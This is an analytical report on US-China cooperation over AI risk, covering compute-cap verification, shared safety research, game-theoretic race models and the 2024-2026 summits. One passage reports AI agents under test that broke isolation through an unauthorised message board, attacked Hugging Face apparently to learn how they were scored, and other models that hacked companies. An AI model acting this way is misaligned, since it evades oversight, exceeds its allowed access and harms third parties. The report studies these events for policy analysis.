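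Their argument is also a weaker objection to a capability limit than it first appears, because it concerns whether inspectors could tell military AI from civilian AI. A limit meant to prevent loss of control would cover every system above a certain power, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not need to tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the 1930s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have verified such a ban, but every country would have lost its cars and lorries. A cap on all powerful AI would likewise be easier to check than a cap on military AI, but much of the loss would fall on companies, hospitals and scientists.

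### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, but they think a superintelligence project would be different in two ways. It would be distinguishable, because it would need great numbers of specialised chips and the largest data centres, and satellites can detect their construction. It would not be integrated into the economy or the armed forces, because nobody can depend on a system that does not exist. A government could protect most of its secrets by running its military AI in separate buildings. Katzke and Futerman add that an agreement would be valuable enough for states to tolerate some leaks.

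The first part of their December 2024 claim has become harder to defend. Analysts can use satellite photographs of a data centre to help estimate its power supply, but not to determine whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Companies build enormous data centres for commercial reasons, and some openly aim to build superintelligence, so the forbidden project might be an ordinary company's next product.

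Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that two technical trends could undermine their argument. One is distributed training, which means training one model in several places at once. Google was doing this across multiple data centres in 2023, and a year later the start-up Prime Intellect trained a small language model on machines spread over three continents, though it was far behind the best models of its time. Splitting up a huge project is still difficult, but if a government managed it, there would be no single giant building for a satellite to find, and inspectors would have to track the chips instead.

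The other trend is towards more efficient algorithms. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a project that needs 80,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years. A fixed cap would therefore allow more capable systems every year. To keep the cap equally strict, governments would have to lower it repeatedly, and inspectors would have to enter smaller data centres that do more ordinary work.

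The claim about integration is weaker still. Nobody yet uses a superintelligence, but inspectors would examine the chips, code and engineers that might produce one, and these already serve other purposes. Vaynman and Volpe cite Anthropic's 2024 announcement that an American nuclear agency was using the company's Claude model in a top-secret environment to evaluate risks. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so a Chinese inspector at any of these companies would be visiting an American military supplier.

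Katzke and Futerman's argument still has some force. The most advanced projects need far more chips and electricity than almost anything else, and few companies can make the chips, so governments could probably verify a limit on these projects with less intrusion than Vaynman and Volpe expect AI agreements to require in general. But verification gets harder as algorithms improve and armed forces come to rely on the same companies. Two governments that wait for better relations before negotiating may therefore be less able to verify a limit, even if they trust each other more.

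### Which safety research rivals can share

Rivals who cannot agree on limits might still work together on making AI safer. In their paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues judge areas of safety research by four dangers: that the work will make AI more capable everywhere, that it will help the rival catch up or pull ahead, that it will expose other national secrets, and that it will give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

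Bucknall and colleagues consider two areas comparatively suitable for cooperation. One is research on verification, meaning ways to confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. A method that confirms a stated figure need not reveal how the system works or improve it. The researchers could still learn too much about each other's chips, and one side might plant a weakness that later lets it cheat. To reduce the risk of a planted weakness, Bucknall and colleagues would publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws.

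The other area is protocols, or written rules of good practice. These mostly record what both sides already know, so they reveal little. A shared definition of an "AI incident", for example, would help two governments understand each other's reports. The main danger is that governments and companies often push for standards that favour their own industries.

Shared infrastructure, such as a common computing centre for safety research, is riskier because a partner could use it to build more capable systems. Cooperating on tests of what AI can do is also difficult. A serious test of whether a model could attack a power grid might require details of the grid. Testers also look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and these methods can be useful outside testing. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule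 out cooperation in these areas, and they regard tests for false or biased content as fairly harmless.

Their ratings are expert judgements, but there is some evidence that political hostility does not stop this kind of work. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-authors.

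### Why a safer system may also be a better weapon

Alignment research is the hardest to classify, because a method that made a system like Juniper obedient would also make commanders more willing to use it. Civilian AI already shows a similar effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers like the ones rated highly, is a safety technique that also makes chatbots more useful to customers.

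A government may still gain by giving its rival an alignment method, for the same reason that Washington described its warhead locks to Moscow. Suppose that the rival is going to build a superintelligence whatever happens. Let L be the harm to the government if the rival keeps control of the system, and D the harm if nobody does. A method that lowers the risk of losing control by r is then worth

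r(D − L)

to the government that gives it away. Sharing pays whenever catastrophe would be worse than subjection. If D is 9, L is 1 and the method cuts the risk from 20 to 5 percent, the gift is worth 1.2 to the giver. If the government regards subjection as equally bad, the gift is worth nothing, and a government that cares a great deal about its rank may see things that way.

The calculation changes if the rival might otherwise have held back. In the LessWrong post's model, with the same numbers, a state has a reason not to build only when the risk exceeds 10 percent. A method that cuts the risk to 5 percent removes that reason for both states. If they were already racing, each would expect to lose 0.45 instead of 1.8. If both had been holding back, each would expect to lose 0.45 instead of nothing, because the lower risk would lead them to race. Alignment methods are therefore most worth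 sharing between rivals who have failed to agree on a halt. Two governments close to agreeing on one would need to settle it first, or find a method good enough to make the remaining risk negligible.

### From an incident channel to a halt

The possible agreements differ in how much inspection they would need, and in what each side would have to give up militarily and believe about the other. They run roughly from easiest to hardest.

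1. **A channel for reporting incidents.** It costs no military strength and needs no inspection. Each government has to trust the other only to answer, and not to exploit every embarrassing report.

2. **Common definitions and safety protocols.** These have almost no military cost if they leave out military systems. Governments can compare published rules without visiting each other's laboratories. They need little trust, though each will watch for standards that favour the other's companies.

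3. **Joint research on verification.** The military cost is small if the researchers avoid secret hardware. Each side can examine the code itself, so it does not have to take the other's honesty for granted.

4. **Shared tests.** Tests for ordinary faults cost little, and each country can run them on its own models and exchange the results. Tests of hacking or weapons skills could reveal weak points and teach the rival how to get more out of its systems. If either side wanted proof that the results were genuine, it would need some access to the other's models, and both would need to trust the visiting experts.

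5. **Shared alignment methods.** The cost is that the rival's military AI may become more dependable. The giver needs no inspection, because it is not relying on a promise. It has to believe that a rival in control of its AI is less dangerous than one that has lost control. The receiver has to believe that the method contains no trap, as Pakistan's officials wondered about American warhead locks.

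6. **A cap on computing power.** Both sides would give up the military uses of any system above the cap. Inspectors would have to count chips and check how large data centres used them, including military ones. Devices that reported only the amount of computing could protect other secrets, but such devices are at an early stage. Each government would need considerable confidence that the other had no hidden chips and was not using inspections to choose targets.

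7. **A halt to more powerful AI.** This has the highest military cost, since both sides would give up whatever the next generation of general-purpose systems could do for them, though they could keep specialised weapons. Inspectors would have to watch data centres and also look for research on better algorithms, which can take place in an ordinary office. They could not hope to find all of it. Each government would have to rely partly on its rival being too afraid of misaligned AI to cheat.

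## Whether governments believe in the danger, and believe that their rivals do

The danger of misaligned AI can restrain a government only if that government believes in it. Katzke and Futerman's argument in *The Manhattan Trap* relies on states being well informed about superintelligence. Real governments may not be, and a government that believes in the danger must still judge whether its rival does too.

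### When one government is less worried than the other

In the LessWrong model, if victory is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −9, a state has a reason to hold back only if it puts the risk of losing control above 10 percent. Suppose one government puts the risk at 5 percent and its rival at 20 percent. The table shows what each would expect, by its own estimate.

| Outcome | Government that puts the risk at 5% | Government that puts the risk at 20% |
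|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | +0.5 | −1 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only its rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

The less worried government does better by building, whatever the other does. The more worried government knows this, so it expects −1.8 if it builds and −2.6 if it doesn't. It therefore builds too, although it would much rather that neither did.

However, the less worried government still prefers mutual restraint to a race, because 0 is better than −0.45. It might sign a treaty, but it would be tempted to cheat, since it would gain 0.5 by building while its rival held back. An expected penalty of more than 0.5 would remove the temptation. The more worried government would then need to be only 44 percent confident that the penalty would work. Two governments that disagree about the danger can therefore still reach an agreement, but they must rely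 more on inspection and enforcement, which are especially difficult between enemies.

Uncertainty about a rival's beliefs can cause a race even when the two governments agree about the risk. Suppose both put the risk at 20 percent, but neither knows what the other thinks. Each will build if it thinks there is more than a 56 percent chance that its rival is unworried and will build regardless.

Governments cannot easily solve this problem by talking. An unworried government has a reason to exaggerate the danger, because frightening its rival into holding back improves its own expected result from −0.45 to 0.5. A government's warnings are therefore weak evidence of what it believes. Actions that require a sacrifice, such as slowing its own laboratories or disclosing its own accidents, are better evidence.

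### Experiments on a catastrophe at an unknown point

Governments might agree that a danger exists without knowing where it begins. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how this uncertainty affects cooperation. They had 500 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game for real money in groups of ten.

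Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. A student could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged individual contributions, but they were free to break their pledges.

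The number of chips needed was 150 on average in every version of the game. Only the uncertainty around that number changed.

| Chips needed to avoid the loss | Groups out of ten that bought enough to be certain of safety | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 (the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss) | 80% |
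| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third versions, although they differed very little. When the range was widest, most students bought either nothing or just the ten cheap chips, and only two of the hundred bought all twenty.

The collapse came where Barrett and Dannenberg's theory predicted. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents, after the 5 cents that come back. If the number needed lies between 145 and 155, each chip in that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by a tenth. Avoiding a tenth of a €15 loss is worth €1.50, so the chip is worth buying. If the range is 140 to 160, each chip reduces the chance by only a twentieth, which is worth 75 cents. A selfish player would then leave the expensive chips to others. In general, cooperation can last only if the width of the range is no more than

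X / (c − b)

where X is the loss to each player, c the price of an expensive chip and b what the buyer gets back. In the experiment this came to 15.8 chips. A larger loss would allow more uncertainty. If each student had stood to lose €30, the limit would have been about 32 chips, and even the groups facing a range of 135 to 165 would have had a reason to cooperate.

AI developers face the same kind of uncertainty, because nobody knows which AI system would be the first to escape control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superintelligence, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more money, but the top one kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. The political scientist Matthew Rendall quotes the comparison in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of his work on the history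 of nuclear weapons.

Suppose the deadly rung is equally likely to be any of the next twenty, each safe rung is worth 1 to the state that reaches it, and catastrophe is a loss of 9. The first step carries a 5 percent risk, so it seems worth taking. The risk grows with each step but does not reach 10 percent, the break-even point, until the eleventh. A government that judged each step separately would take ten steps, at a total risk of 50 percent.

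Doubt about whether the danger exists makes matters worse. If a government thought there was an even chance that none of the twenty rungs was deadly, each safe step would make it more sceptical of the danger. Its estimate of the risk of the next step would never reach 5 percent, and it would climb to the top. A government that knew the fifteenth rung was deadly would stop at the fourteenth.

The experiment differs from an AI race in two ways that make restraint harder for states than it was for the students. The students' contributions were pooled, so one selfish player did not doom the group, whereas one careless state could cause an AI catastrophe alone. The students also could not gain power over one another. However, two governments have fewer partners to worry about than a student in a group of ten, and they could lose far more than €15. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a large enough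 loss can make up for a lot of uncertainty, but only if the players believe in the loss. The students knew that the loss was real and exactly how large it was.

Barrett and Dannenberg also report that uncertainty about the size of a catastrophe, unlike uncertainty about where it begins, did not affect cooperation in earlier research. Washington and Beijing may therefore not need to agree on whether uncontrolled AI would kill everyone or do terrible damage short of that. Agreeing on which systems are dangerous would help them more.

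### How rivalry affects what leaders fear

Nathan Sears, a political scientist, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why states fail to act against threats to humanity. According to *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a tribute on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thought the outcome depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed or competed, because no world government can act for everyone. Leaders can see a new danger as a threat to humanity or to their own nation. Sears thought their choice depended on how stable the balance of power was, what powerful groups at home wanted, and what the leaders believed. Efforts to protect humanity fail when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

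Sears studied attempts to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. The atomic case fits his thesis well. In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic work. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Both governments knew how destructive atomic bombs were, but each worried more about what the other would do with them.

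The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to interpret. The superpowers agreed to ban a whole class of weapons, but President Nixon had already given up America's in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little need of them. American restraint probably owed at least as much to the weapons' low military value as to a sense of common danger. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme.

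Sears's thesis seriously challenges the idea that AI is an exception to Gray's rule. The argument for an exception assumes that governments recognise the danger before they find out whether hostility prevents a deal. If Sears is right, hostility also affects whether they recognise it. An American official who thinks of AI mainly as a contest with China may hear a warning about misalignment and conclude only that Chinese AI is dangerous. Relations would then have to improve before the two governments could see that they faced a common danger. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, similarly argues that protecting humanity from nuclear war chiefly requires the great powers to restore their relations.

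Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026, *European Journal of International Relations*) builds on Sears's work. When the atomic bomb was new, leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy or even a world government. President Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb required such extraordinary measures, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. Truman and Stalin resemble the two governments in the table, one more worried than the other.

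By the time most people recognised the danger, the bomb was hard to get rid of because so much already depended on it. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to control before anyone can be sure that it is harmful.

Rendall also argues that nuclear deterrence is a tempting gamble for each generation. Most people believe it makes major wars rarer, and it will probably not fail in any given year. The people alive now get most of the benefit, while other countries and future generations bear most of the expected harm. Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They thought of it as a distant danger they could do nothing about. Rendall suggests that misaligned AI could seem similar if the risk were high over many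 years but low in each one.

However, this history is also a reason not to wait for better relations. The United States and Russia were on good terms for much of the 1990s and dismantled many of their warheads, but each kept thousands. If companies and armed forces come to depend on advanced AI while their governments are still hostile, a later improvement in relations may have a similarly limited effect.

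Governments also neglect such dangers for reasons other than rivalry. Even governments on friendly terms have put off dealing with climate change. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) write in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that every attempt so far to have states treat nuclear weapons or climate change as an emergency for all humanity has failed, and they look for an explanation in how people think about time. Hostile leaders have also sometimes recognised a common danger, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did after the Cuban missile crisis, although they went on building missiles.

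### What Washington and Beijing appear to believe

Trump has spoken of AI as both a danger and a prize. In January 2025 he talked about AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away", which Brundage and Werner took as a sign that he understood the risk of losing control. But the phrase is vague, and he has spoken much more clearly about winning. Rendall and colleagues quote his statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" from September 2026.

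The administration's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, acknowledged that even developers poorly understand how their most advanced systems work. It called for research on controlling them, partly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. The plan treats misalignment more as a product fault than as a threat to the country that builds the system. Rendall and colleagues find that the administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned, and note that its early staff cuts targeted most federal employees who worked on AI, including on AI safety.

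The government has since paid more attention to superintelligence, at least in name. The Commerce Department's AI safety body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, said the centre's officials had recently received requests to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The requests could mean the White House takes superintelligence more seriously, or that it wants more control over the centre's findings. Beijing would have less reason to trust a safety finding that the White House could influence.

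Chinese official documents are more explicit about loss of control. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. In July 2026, Xi said that AI must remain under human control. Thorbecke cites research by Concordia AI, a group that studies AI safety in China, which found that the number of Chinese papers published each month on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Officials who had worried mostly about what AI might say were also paying more attention to the actions it might take.

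Some of the growth in papers probably reflects growth in AI research overall, and a researcher's paper does not show what the Politburo thinks. Chinese companies have been less careful than the documents suggest they should be. Only five of the ten leading developers published safety test results with any of their releases over the past year, according to Concordia.

This evidence does not show what probability either government assigns to losing control of AI. Both have acknowledged the risk, but neither has given up much because of it. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. That could reflect caution, a shortage of chips, or doubt that superintelligence is possible.

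The two countries' beliefs about each other may be a bigger obstacle. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, argues that they already share many concerns about AI but doubt each other's restraint, so each first asks whether a proposal would help the other side. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says Chinese diplomats tend to see trust as a condition for cooperation, while Western governments expect to build it gradually through rules and transparency. If so, Chinese diplomats already hold a view close to the rule that relations must improve first. But Xiao thinks AI is a reason to relax that rule, and recommends limited cooperation, such as exchanging information about accidents, without waiting for trust.

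Many Americans are convinced that China is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, says this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if officials think regulation helps China. Sears described this kind of domestic pressure. The companies would presumably oppose costly rules even if relations were good, but hostility makes their argument more persuasive.

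A false belief about a rival can do more harm than a false belief about AI. If Washington wrongly concluded that Beijing was racing, it would have a reason to race too, almost regardless of how dangerous it thought AI was. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thorbecke quotes, expects leaders to "assume the worst" when they cannot see what the other side is doing about safety.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in changed official views

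In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, described what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so this was misalignment rather than misuse. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems.

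Trump's chief technology adviser followed the incident closely, and members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let federal authorities force an AI model to shut down, according to TechNews' *OpenAI 代理失控釀網攻，白宮提「AI 強制關閉」法案* (2026). Trump said he was looking at controls on AI.

Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, critics in both parties thought the government had done too little. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*, a Reuters report from August 2026, quoted Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, who both blamed the president's closeness to the AI industry. Technology companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to support his 2024 campaign and an allied political committee. The administration's plan for the government to test models with advanced hacking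 skills before their release dated from June, before the break-in. The tests were voluntary and would cover only a few models.

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for "voluntary slowdowns" until companies had agreed on common safety standards, as Thorbecke reported, while Trump played down calls for a slowdown. The break-in may have encouraged the two governments to resume talks on AI that autumn, but there is little sign that it changed what either was willing to give up.

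One reason may be that the break-in looked like ordinary cybercrime. Officials already know how to respond to hacking and can do so without deciding whether AI might escape human control. The break-in also showed how capable the agents were. A general who read that hundreds of AI agents had worked together to break into a company might worry about losing control of such agents but also want to have them.

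An incident can therefore make AI seem more valuable as well as more dangerous. If a government's estimates of the danger and the value rise together, as Aschenbrenner expected, it may still choose to race.

A warning is also of limited use if it does not show where the danger begins. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below a certain amount, everyone lost 90 percent of what they had left. Some groups knew the amount was $120, while others were told only that it was between $0 and $240.

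Halfway through the game, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the amount lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Only the more precise warning improved cooperation, and even then many groups could not be sure of avoiding the loss. A vague warning about AI might similarly come too late to rescue an agreement that governments had already given up on.

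The Hugging Face break-in was a vague warning in this sense. It showed that current systems could break rules on a large scale, but not how much more capable a system would have to be before nobody could stop it. An incident would be more informative if a system resisted serious attempts to shut it down and investigators could identify the abilities that let it resist. Officials would find it harder to treat such an incident as ordinary hacking, and negotiators would have a clearer idea of what to limit.

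The location of the incident would matter too. If it happened in an American laboratory, Chinese officials might blame American carelessness and assume that their own developers would do better. Americans might react the same way to a Chinese accident. Similar failures in both countries would be harder to dismiss, especially if each government could investigate its own failure and knew that the other had reached the same conclusion.

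Two rival governments might come to believe in the danger before an accident happens. Researchers in both countries could agree on a test of whether AI systems resist shutdown, run it separately on their own models and compare the results, much as American and Soviet scientists compared their models of nuclear winter in 1983. Neither government would have to trust the other's warnings, because its own scientists would have seen the same behaviour. But the researchers would have to test models still in development, because results from an old, weak model would be of little use in predicting how the next one behaves. Both governments are most reluctant to discuss the models they are still developing.

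## American and Chinese talks on AI as a test of the claim

American and Chinese leaders have discussed the dangers of AI at four summits since late 2024. Their talks are a more direct test than any Cold War case of whether a shared danger can lead rivals to reach an agreement before their relations improve.

### What each view predicts

If the danger of misaligned AI is enough by itself to bring about agreements, we should expect the American and Chinese governments to take up the subject after alarming accidents or sudden leaps in capability, and to keep working on it while they quarrel over tariffs and Taiwan. If relations have to improve first, we should expect the talks to begin after a trade truce, advance at friendly summits and stall when relations worsen.

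The content of an agreement matters as well as its timing. A verified limit on AI would surprise Gray's followers, but a hotline or a joint statement would not. If the talks produce no limits, supporters of the exception can reply that the danger is not yet obvious enough, so their view is hard to refute with only a two-year record.

### A statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. On the same day Biden announced steep new tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods. The meeting went ahead but produced no joint statement.

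Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' written accounts, they affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for prudence in developing military AI. They signed no treaty, and neither side offered the other a way to check its compliance.

The statement required almost no sacrifice, since neither government seems to have wanted a machine to be able to start a nuclear war. The United States had already adopted the same policy on its own in 2022, and China's leaders have always kept their warheads under tight central control.

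Relations were poor, though calmer than in early 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Beijing had suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. In the three weeks after Lima, Washington approved another arms sale to Taiwan and restricted exports of advanced memory chips for AI. President-elect Trump promised an extra 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and China banned exports to the United States of several metals used in semiconductors. Neither side withdrew the statement on nuclear weapons.

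That gives the exception some support, since the two governments agreed on a common danger and stood by the agreement through a bad month in their relations. But neither had to do anything more to keep the statement in place, and neither would have gained anything by renouncing it. The talks on nuclear arms required officials to keep meeting, and Beijing was willing to cancel them to make a point about Taiwan. A regular dialogue on AI could be cancelled for similar reasons.

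Trump took office in January 2025, and by April the United States and China had imposed tariffs of more than 100 percent on each other's goods. The two governments held no formal talks on AI that year, although AI systems were improving quickly. Hostility may explain this, but the new administration was also less interested in AI safety than Biden's had been. After Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in October 2025, more than six months passed before the next step in the AI talks.

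### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. Asia Times (2026) reported that it produced Chinese commitments on soybeans, energy and aircraft. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two countries agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

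The agreement on AI was a promise to talk. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Four months later Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody had signed anything on AI in Beijing. The AI chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not being shipped.

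The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* pointed out that the American fact sheet did not mention Taiwan, although the subject had reportedly been prominent in private. The two sides also meant different things by stability. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) judged that strategic competition was unchanged. The visit therefore eased a hostile relationship but fell well short of a rapprochement.

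### Washington, September 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 21 July Reuters reported that the American and Chinese governments planned to hold AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first under Trump. The two leaders had agreed in May to hold talks, so the break-in cannot explain that decision, though it may have made the meeting more urgent.

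The first exchange took place shortly before the summit, during trade negotiations between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

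After Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, Beijing published a list of eight outcomes, reproduced in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Under one, the two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Others covered tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, an extension of the trade arrangements negotiated in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, and the lease of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

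The list contained nothing on Taiwan or chips, although Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) counted Taiwan and technology competition among the questions the summit left unresolved.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts on AI, which are nearly identical. The White House called the new body the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, so the American title does not mean the two governments had agreed to discuss systems far more capable than people. The White House said both sides had adopted the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The White House promised the next exchange "by November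 2026", and Beijing promised it "in November 2026".

The leaders differed more in their public statements. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said that AI development should always remain under human control. Earlier that week, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He could hold that position and still approve an incident channel, because the channel does not restrict what anyone may build.

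Neither government has explained how the channel will work. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November Bessent had said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

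The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents was more precise, since it named the events that each side had to report. Nobody outside the American and Chinese governments can tell whether Washington would have had to inform Beijing when American AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company based in the United States.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers could rent computing power. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later.

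The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to communicate and coordinate more closely on the safety risks of AI and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own proposal and doesn't indicate that Trump accepted it. It does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Xi also warned that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said his government did not support Taiwanese independence, which was already American policy.

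The American claims went further. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In a December column, Thorbecke quoted him as speaking of "joint guardrails", again without details. On the day of the meeting, Trump also said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

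Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, 2026). His two phrases differ in scope, because most military decisions are not major actions. A promise covering every decision would affect drones and missile defences, but one limited to major actions would change very little.

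Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement Bessent described, and that a week later neither side had explained how it would work. The agreement is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it rests on one official's word, whereas both governments put the Lima statement in writing. It would also do little about misalignment, because an officer who has to approve every attack can stop an AI from starting a war by mistake but not from escaping from a laboratory.

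The trade talks were also unfinished. Reuters reported that Trump and Xi would probably have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. BigGo Finance reported that they had already agreed to maintain the truce, which expires in January 2027, but Reuters's more cautious account is probably more reliable.

The AI dialogue has met at least once, in September, a few days before the leaders formally established it. It is unclear whether the next exchange took place. EconoTimes described it on 17 November as still to come, and a week later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) gave November as its date. Neither government appears to have announced a meeting by the end of the month. The discussion in Shenzhen may have replaced it, or officials may have met quietly. The dialogue's only visible result so far is the plan for an incident channel.

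### Whether the danger or the thaw produced the talks

The timing of the talks gives the exception some support. The Geneva meeting went ahead on the day of the new tariffs. The leaders talked about AI safety in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened the chip controls that Xi wanted loosened. Bessent said that competition for supremacy in AI would not affect the understanding on military use. None of the 2026 steps would have been likely if Beijing had made cooperation on AI depend on access to chips.

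However, the quarrel over chips did not stop the two governments' other talks either. In Shenzhen they continued to discuss tariffs, farm exports and the truce. The fact that the AI talks also continued therefore does not show that they would outlast a serious break in relations.

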